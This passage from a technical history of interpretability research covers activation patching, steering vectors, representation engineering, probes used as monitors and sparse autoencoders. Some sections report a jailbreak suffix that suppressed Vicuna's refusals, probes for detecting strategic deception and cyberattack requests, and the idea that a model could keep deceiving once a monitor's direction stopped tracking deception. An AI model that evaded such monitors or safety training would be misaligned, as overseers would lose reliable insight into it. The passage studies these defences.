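By this time, papers on activation patching were giving earlier research more credit. Unlike the popular 2022 guide, the papers Neel Nanda co-wrote from 2023 onward cite the gender-bias study, and several also cite Geiger's work. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching.

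### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers of a model to edit, and took the success of the edits as support for the tracing. They compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them for each of 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, measuring how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME could insert a false answer by editing that layer.

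Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise added to the subject.

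Hase and colleagues still saw some value in tracing, because it had drawn attention to the last word of the subject, which is a good place to edit. Their explanation is that tracing shows where information passes through the network, while an edit elsewhere can override that information. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2020, when a probe's accuracy did not predict the damage from removing the information it had found. Been Kim, who had worked on TCAV and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, co-wrote the editing study, so at least one person brought experience of such mismatches to it. The editing result was new because it required a way to edit individual facts.

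### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues had run into a different difficulty in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 picks "Mary" after a sentence about Mary and John. When they disabled the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads took over much of the copying. They found these backup heads only by disabling whole groups together. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation more generally and called it the "hydra effect".

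Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, disrupting a component that adds 1 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The component's effect would usually still be visible, but a ranking by importance could place it far too low.

XAI researchers had already seen deletion tests fail because of redundancy when they removed scattered pixels from photographs. The new finding in language models was that the remaining components changed their behaviour in response to the deletion, within a single run and without retraining.

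### A direction that works only when patched

Patching a whole head or layer is crude if the information of interest lies along one direction in its activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

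To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one changes only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\text{patched}_B = \text{act}_B + (v \cdot \text{act}_A - v \cdot \text{act}_B)\,v$$

Suppose a layer has two activations and the rest of the network reads only the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so the prompts differ only in the activation that has no effect on the output. Patching either activation from A into B, or both, therefore leaves the output unchanged. But patching only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, does change it. The projections of A and B onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activations and gives (0, 1). The output changes even though this layer contributes nothing to the difference between the two prompts' outputs.

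Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. A single direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They did not reject patching along directions altogether, because they found a direction for the same information in the residual stream that held up under further tests. Their argument also helps explain the editing results, since a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to a patch of this kind and can activate a dormant path in a layer that does not store the fact.

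Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a representation. The dormant path could also be described as two real effects that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues considered possible but implausible for so many layers. Either way, patching the whole component is a useful check that takes little work. If it has no effect but patching the direction has a large one, the direction needs more evidence.

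Makelov and colleagues' geometric argument was new, but they took their skepticism from earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which they included both *Sanity Checks* and the study of misleading neurons in BERT.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Causal tracing corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Adding noise reproduced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in GPT-2 XL's early-to-middle MLP layers. The peak was a fifth to a half as high when the subject was replaced instead, and it hardly stood out.

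They also tried to recover the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the task with Mary and John, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but the detected heads differed between the two corruptions. When they measured effects by logit difference, noise revealed one of the two main heads that register a repeated name, and replacement revealed neither. Both corruptions missed two of the three name movers, so a researcher who ran only the standard sweep would have recovered a badly incomplete circuit.

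Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Under noise, one attention head that normally helps by signalling a repeated name appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They called this evidence tentative and did not claim that the noise results were wrong. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

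Kindermans and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an integrated gradients map explains a prediction only relative to a baseline. In patching, the corrupted prompt is the baseline. Patching researchers seem to have rediscovered this lesson, although Nanda knew some of the saliency literature, and the similarity is weak evidence for either rediscovery or borrowing. Language researchers have one advantage, because a sentence about another landmark is a more natural baseline than a black photograph.

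### Many explanations for one behaviour

In an OR gate, either A or B alone reproduces the behaviour, so two researchers could report circuits with nothing in common and both be right. With ten interchangeable components instead of two, any non-empty subset would reproduce the behaviour, giving 1,023 different circuits.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles out one of them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. The same problem arises when researchers start from an algorithm instead of a circuit. They score the algorithm by how often swaps in the network match the corresponding changes in the algorithm, usually on a random sample of inputs, but nobody can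 list every other algorithm that might have scored as well.

*Dead Salmons* also cites a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues for the finding that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks. A flexible enough search for a match between an algorithm and a network may itself create the structure it appears to find, much as a large probe can.

These results come mainly from small networks, where a complete search is feasible. Large models have more components that could substitute for each other, so the problem is unlikely to disappear as models grow. *Dead Salmons* recommends restricting the admissible explanations if too many fit because they are too flexible, and making more targeted interventions if the network really contains several sufficient mechanisms.

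The comparison with a random network was borrowed, with acknowledgement, from probing, and the concept of identifiability comes from statistics. The main new finding was that intervening on a network does not by itself produce a unique explanation, although many researchers had hoped it would.

### The interaction that patching includes

In June 2026, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, returned to mediation analysis to work out what patching measures. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt when the component has its corrupted value. The two directions of patching then measure

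$$\text{restoring} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{disrupting} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

and subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The interaction is how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For the AND gate it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the OR gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Disrupting, the more common practice, therefore measures the component's own effect plus the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the disrupting effect "natural" and the restoring effect "pure", but Pearl and the gender-bias study used "natural" for the restoring effect.

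Transformers make interactions hard to avoid. The residual stream carries information around every head and MLP block, and later layers combine it non-linearly with whatever the component added. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ measures the average curvature of the rest of the network. If the rest of the network responds in a straight line, the interaction is zero. It also shrinks if the prompts are nearly the same.

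A correlation of 1 would mean that the two directions of patching ranked the attention heads in the same order. In GPT-2 small, changing one word between singular and plural gave a correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, swapping the names gave 0.919, but changing all the names so that none repeated gave 0.509. That last change gave only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* checked for this interaction in 2020 by comparing each head's effect in the "she" sentence with its effect in the "he" sentence. The two effects were close: a straight line relating them had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the prompts differed by a single pronoun, which keeps the interaction small. The check was sound for those heads and sentences, but it did not justify assuming the same elsewhere.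 Even on a gender-bias task from the 2020 work, the two rankings of heads correlated at only 0.603. Many heads have tiny effects, so small interactions may be enough to reorder them.

The heads in the circuit for Mary and John show how much can depend on the direction. The effects below are in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets:

| Head (layer, number) | Role | Restoring | Disrupting | Interaction |
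|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 | copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9, 6 | copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10, 10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 5, 5 | induction head | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 8, 6 | steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 10, 7 | favours the wrong name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

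Someone who only disrupted heads would conclude that one of the main name movers harms the model. They would also rank first a head that seems unimportant when heads are only restored. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that heads like the latter contribute only when particular later components are active.

Groups of heads interact too. Disrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is disrupted. This undermines a common test of a circuit's faithfulness, which disrupts everything outside the circuit and measures the loss in performance, because the result combines many individual effects with the interactions between them.

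The interaction value for a single head shows that it interacts with something, but not with what, so a negative value is not enough to identify a backup component. Three of the four backup heads most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the main name movers were working. Wang and colleagues had to knock out whole groups of heads to identify what a head interacted with, and no less demanding method exists yet. For 22 of the 26 heads, the restoring effect varied between prompts by more than its average size.

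Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions instead of trying to remove them, since a large interaction is a sign that a conclusion depends on the prompts. They also found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 small benchmark transformers compiled from known programs. A method could therefore do well on such benchmarks and fail on a trained model.

Very little of the underlying algebra is new. Tyler VanderWeele published the decomposition in 2013, and in 2020 the gender-bias study named the no-interaction assumption and cited the statisticians who had described it. Most later patching work did not take the assumption into account, though Heimersheim and Nanda explained the asymmetry with AND and OR gates. The 2026 work credits earlier research and adds the link to curvature and the measurements in language models.

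### Gradients return

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed for this purpose in 2022, estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corrupt}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

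Here $n$ is a component's activation, $L$ is the measure of behaviour, and the gradient comes from the clean run. This is the old gradient-times-input method, applied inside the network with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Kramár and colleagues trace the approximation to work from 2016 and 2017 on making networks smaller.

Saturation is one of two failures of attribution patching that would have been familiar to saliency researchers. It occurs when the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change would alter the output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had warned in 2021 that this happens when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position, so Nanda at least knew of the danger beforehand.

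Gradient-based estimates of patching effects can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might have a direct effect of 1.0 and an opposite effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient puts the opposite effect at −1.0, the estimated total is zero and the component does not appear in the results.

Kramár and colleagues corrected for both saturation and cancellation in AtP\*. For saturation, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel out. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and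 the corrections recovered many that it had missed.

Saliency researchers had no agreed right answer to check a map against. Kramár and colleagues could run the exact patch on the highest-ranked components and discard false positives. To look for important components that the gradient had missed, they patched random subsets of the rest and calculated an upper limit on the effect of any one component. That calculation works best when the components' effects roughly add up, an assumption that fails when components interact.

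## Concept directions used for steering and monitoring, 2023–2026

From 2023, researchers increasingly added a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a language model's activations to make the model more cheerful, more truthful or more likely to refuse a harmful request. Activation patching, by contrast, copies in an activation that the model produced on another prompt. A steering vector can also serve as a monitor, because projecting the model's activations onto it gives a running score for the concept.

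### From two prompts to a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only two prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, saved the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. While the model processed a new prompt, they multiplied the difference by a chosen strength $c$ and added it at the same layer:

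$$a' = a + c\,(a_{+} - a_{-})$$

Suppose the layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The difference is (2, −1). At a strength of 3, this adds (6, −3) to the activations on the new prompt, changing them from (4, 6) to (10, 3). The rest of the model then runs on the changed values.

Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, but a single pair also differs in accidental ways. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of these accidental differences. The method in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) takes the average activation over texts with the desired property and subtracts the average over a sample of training text.

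This is nearly the same calculation as the fast version of a concept activation vector (CAV) from Schmalwasser and colleagues, which points from the average over all the images to the average over the concept images. If half of the images are random, the overall average lies midway between the random average and the concept average, so the vector points in the direction from the random average to the concept average. Replacing the images with texts gives the mean-centred steering vector, apart from its length.

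A trained classifier can also guide steering. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used linear probes to find attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations in the direction associated with true statements. Two of Li's co-authors, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had worked on TCAV, the original test with CAVs.

### A small step and a large one

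TCAV measures how fast an output $h$ changes at the start of a step along a concept's direction $v$. Steering takes the whole step, and its effect is the sum of the sensitivities along the way:

$$h(a + cv) - h(a) = \int_0^c \nabla h(a + tv) \cdot v \; dt$$

Integrated gradients uses the same kind of sum, and it helps for the same reason, which is that the sensitivity at one point can mispredict the effect of a large step. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the sensitivity is zero, but steering by −2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. At $x = 0$ the sensitivity is 1, so a linear estimate predicts that a step of 5 adds 5, but it adds only 1.

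Steering also produces text that people can read, so they may notice behavior that nobody thought to test for. A TCAV score covers only one output, which the researcher picks in advance.

However, a large step can move the activations to a point that no input would produce. In the toy network that rates film reviews, (−1, 1) is the direction for fewer exclamation marks. Taking three steps in that direction from (4, 2) gives (1, 5), which would require a review with minus two exclamation marks. Kumar and Ahuja warn that a highly non-linear model behaves unpredictably in such regions. They were discussing deleting concepts, but the warning applies equally to adding them.

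A concept direction is also specific to a layer. Nicolson and colleagues showed that CAVs for the same concept at different layers can be inconsistent. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3)$. Adding 2 to an activation of 4 raises the result from 1 to 3, but adding 2 to an activation of 0 leaves it at 0, so no single vector added at the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues also found that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in an image. Position in the text may play a similar role in language models, and steering methods differ on whether they add the vector at the first few tokens, the last one or all of them.

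### What steering costs

Turner and colleagues gave two models the start of a film review and steered them to continue it with the opposite sentiment. A classifier judged whether they had succeeded. Disfluency measures how improbable another language model found the text, so lower is better:

| Model and direction | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
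|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering worked in all four cases but made the text less fluent. The continuations were also less relevant to the original review. Reducing toxic language was harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

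Steering toward a topic was easier. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The vector hardly changed accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions, so the damage to fluency does not imply that the model had lost factual knowledge. The printed examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Turner and colleagues showed the most compelling of three completions for each. They disclosed this and also listed vectors that failed.

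They argued that steering provides stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the model uses the direction, at least in the contexts they examined. NLP researchers had drawn the same distinction between encoded and used information in 2020. But an effect on the output doesn't establish what the direction means. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Nishant Subramani and colleagues froze GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that made the model produce it, often almost perfectly. This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally has a separate concept for each sentence. An optimiser can find a direction that works whether or not the model ordinarily uses it, much as Makelov and colleagues later found for patching. A difference of averages is less prone to this problem because nobody tunes it to produce the desired output.

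### Reading a concept and controlling it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used directions for both steering and monitoring, covering honesty, emotion, bias and other concepts. They presented their approach as a "top-down" alternative to mechanistic interpretability, studying patterns across a whole layer instead of neurons and circuits.

To find a direction for truthfulness, they gave the model a statement, asked how truthful the statement was, and recorded the activations at the last token of the question. They did this for 5 to 128 statements, paired them up, and subtracted the activations within each pair. Principal component analysis then found the direction along which these differences varied most. This step needs no labels, although they used a few to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true".

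Zou and colleagues stated that reading a direction from a model's activity shows only a correlation. They listed three stronger tests, which were pushing activity along the direction, removing it to see whether it is necessary, and restoring it to see whether it is sufficient. They took the vocabulary from neuroscience and genetics, but the tests correspond closely to amnesic probing and the two directions of activation patching. They also warned that a direction that is good for reading may not work for control.

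Their claims about honesty went further than this evidence. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the usual test, the model's answer is whichever option it finds most probable as text:

| Llama 2 chat model | Usual test | Model asked to rate each answer | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
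| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the low scores on the usual test came largely from the model knowingly giving false answers. However, they read the activations after asking the model about truthfulness, a question the usual test does not include. The model may work out which answer is true only when prompted to. For the largest model, asking the question alone accounted for most of the improvement. Asking has become a stronger alternative to probes as models have improved, because researchers can often get in a written answer what they would once have had to decode from activations.

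An experiment on harmful requests more clearly separates the information a model encodes from the information it uses. Zou and colleagues found a direction in the chat model Vicuna that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. When they added a string of nonsense characters designed to defeat the model's safety training, Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful instructions, even though the direction still identified them with over 90% accuracy.

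Adding the direction to the activations raised refusals of harmful instructions from 16% to 81%, while the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed fell from 98% to 92%. So the direction can affect refusal, even though the attack had prevented it from doing so. But the harmful instructions used to find the direction came from a collection written for testing attacks, and the harmless ones came from ordinary users' conversations, so the direction may also capture differences in style.

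Other results show how hard it is to change one concept alone. Llama 2 normally refused all 500 harmful requests in a set, and it still did with a vector for sadness added. Adding a vector for happiness made it comply with all of them. Subtracting a vector made from racial stereotypes also changed how the model wrote about gender, reducing the share of women among the sarcoidosis patients it described from 97% to 55%. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of a unified representation of bias, but it is equally consistent with the entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues described in CAVs.

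In an experiment on memorisation, Llama 2 completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorisation lowered this to 47.6%. As a control, subtracting a vector with the same numbers in random order lowered it only to 85.4%. Amnesic probing had included the same kind of control.

### Two halves of the same history

In a 2023 post, Yonatan Belinkov complained that the paper *Representation Engineering* ignored five years of research. The post, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, began by welcoming the paper as important work.

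The current version of the paper supports him on language but not on images. Zou and colleagues cite TCAV among the earlier searches for concept directions, as well as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and two other critiques of saliency maps. But they do not cite several earlier studies of language: Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, amnesic probing, the 2018 experiment that corrected a network's verbs by changing its activations, or the steering vectors of Subramani and colleagues.

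Turner and colleagues covered a different part of the history. They credited Subramani for the term "steering vector" and cited an early antecedent, a 2020 method that used classifiers to steer a language model. They traced the idea back to image generators in which a direction could add a smile. They did not cite TCAV or *Sanity Checks*, or mention control tasks. Together, the two papers give a fair account of where steering came from but omit the main NLP work on how probes mislead.

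Researchers had to relearn that a concept direction depends on the examples used to find it. In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two sets of photographs of rocks gave almost unrelated vectors. Zou and colleagues later reported in an appendix that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the randomly sampled examples happened to share a superficial feature, which the method picked up. The problem is probably worse with a handful of examples and thousands of activations, because many directions will separate the examples perfectly.

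Hewitt and Liang's old warning that a large probe could memorise the answers matters less for these methods, because a difference of averages has almost no capacity to memorise. Zou and colleagues also obtained directions from one set of questions and tested them on another, a test that a memorising probe would fail. Stronger models also help with the examples. Zou and colleagues had a model write some of its own, and for the honesty direction they could keep the model's reply the same and change only the instruction before it. This is close to a minimal pair, though the resulting direction may partly encode having received an instruction to lie.

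### Steering across inputs and against simpler methods

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on individual inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, even inputs of the kind used to make it. Some of the variation came from irrelevant features of the examples, such as whether the desired answer was option A or option B, so the warning about confounded examples has held up well for steering. Vectors often worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts a reasonable change of wording made them fail.

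Turner and colleagues had found that steering beat prompting at changing sentiment. They made that comparison on OPT, a 2022 model not specially trained to follow instructions, and the output was very disfluent. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared a wide range of methods on two Gemma 2 models. They scored the steered output on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's request and was fluent. Prompting steered the models best, followed by finetuning. The simple difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the leading methods on either task.

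*AxBench* removes one argument for steering vectors. If a written instruction controls a model better, good control is a weak reason to prefer steering its activations. Steering vectors can still be useful to a researcher who wants to test what a direction does or to change behaviour that a prompt cannot reach.

### Probes as monitors

Concept directions have proved more practical for detection than for steering. A linear probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of compute.

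In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on tasks such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe screening a million responses would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

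János Kramár, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), they reported that existing probes performed badly when moved from short inputs to long ones. Averaging scores across tokens can cause this. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5 in a conversation of 200 tokens and 0.001 in one of 100,000. New probe designs helped with length, but broad reliability also required more varied training data. Combining probes with a language model that examined selected cases improved accuracy while using little compute, and Google deployed probes in Gemini.

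A monitor of this kind can work even if nobody knows whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. A reliable correlation is enough to catch cyberattack requests. Whether the model uses the direction matters more for detecting deception, because a model under pressure to avoid detection could keep deceiving after the direction stopped correlating with deception.

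## Sparse autoencoders and the random-network test, 2023–2026

A probe or a steering vector can only represent a concept that somebody has thought of. From 2023, many mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, so nobody has to guess the right concepts beforehand. A person or another language model then interprets each direction. Researchers who use SAEs face the same question that Adebayo and colleagues asked about saliency maps in 2018, which is whether the method would give equally convincing results on a network that had learned nothing.

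### More features than neurons

Researchers wanted such a method because single neurons are hard to interpret. In one small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

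Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents three features, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only feature 2 is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are (−1, √3). Projecting them onto the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving only feature 2, at its correct strength. But if features 1 and 2 are both present with a strength of 2, the projections are 1, 1 and −2, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

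### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE has to recover the directions from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues used this design:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the model's activations and $f$ lists the strength of each feature. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, with a length of 1, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. The encoder, on the left, computes the strengths. The decoder, on the right, adds up the directions in those proportions to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

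$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

The second term is essential because different sets of strengths can rebuild the same activations perfectly. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) all do so. Their penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 17λ, so training favours the first. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

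Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. An SAE with 4,096 features had one for DNA sequences, one for Arabic script, and three for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. One of the base64 features responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers understood the third only when they decoded the strings it responded to and found readable text.

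However, the number of features for a given concept depends on the size of the SAE. An SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, and one with 16,384 had many more than three. In a still larger SAE, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that larger SAEs split broad features into narrower ones. If so, there may be no correct number of features.

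### Scoring thousands of descriptions

To check whether the features made sense, one of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The scorer read examples from each feature's whole range of activation, because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one if people read just the examples that activate it most strongly.

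Nobody can score tens of thousands of features by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automated method. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature is on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

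In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of open language models. One feature, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and directions found by two older statistical methods, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the model's final layer.

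The random directions were a useful control for testing whether the SAE found better directions than chance. Because they came from a trained network, they could not test whether the network had learned anything worth finding.

### The older problem behind the method

Sparse dictionary learning rebuilds data from a few entries in a large list of directions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1996 to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. NLP researchers later applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, and one team did so with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer and read the text that most activated each direction.

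Bricken and colleagues credited the work on word embeddings, the 2021 study, and a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues that had already used SAEs on a transformer. They also thanked Olshausen, who had worked on dictionary learning for nearly thirty years, for his comments. Dictionary learning therefore reached mechanistic interpretability with most of its history intact.

The connection to image research was less visible. ACE, which groups segments of images into candidate concepts, and CRAFT, a later method based on matrix factorisation, can both be written in the same form as an SAE:

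$$A \approx ZD$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one input, each row of $D$ is a concept's direction, and $Z$ records how strongly each concept is present in each input. In ACE, every row of $Z$ contains a single 1, because each segment belongs to one group. In CRAFT, neither $Z$ nor $D$ contains negative numbers. In an SAE, $Z$ has no negative numbers and is mostly zeros, and $D$ usually has more directions than the layer has activations.

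*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, CRAFT and SAEs as essentially the same dictionary-learning task under different constraints. Thomas Fel had led the work on CRAFT. Bricken and colleagues' history of dictionary learning did not mention concept extraction from images, so the two lines of work probably developed separately until people who knew both connected them.

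Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because a powerful algorithm might recover features that the transformer could not access. This repeats a lesson from probing, where Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about large probes.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Researchers used a random-network control with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the start. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that activations reflect both the text and what the model does to it, so an SAE might only rediscover patterns in the text. To test this, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the same values but destroyed their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled transformer's activations.

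Many features from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. From reading the features, the researchers concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone provided, and they published the features so that others could read them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automated scores also separated the trained and random one-layer models.

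Bricken and colleagues also made a second argument that does not depend on the control. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how the rest of the model uses them. So if a feature that responds to base64 also makes base64 more likely as the next token, the text cannot explain the match. They found such matches for many features, and when they held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that fit the feature's description.

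### Randomised models with billions of parameters

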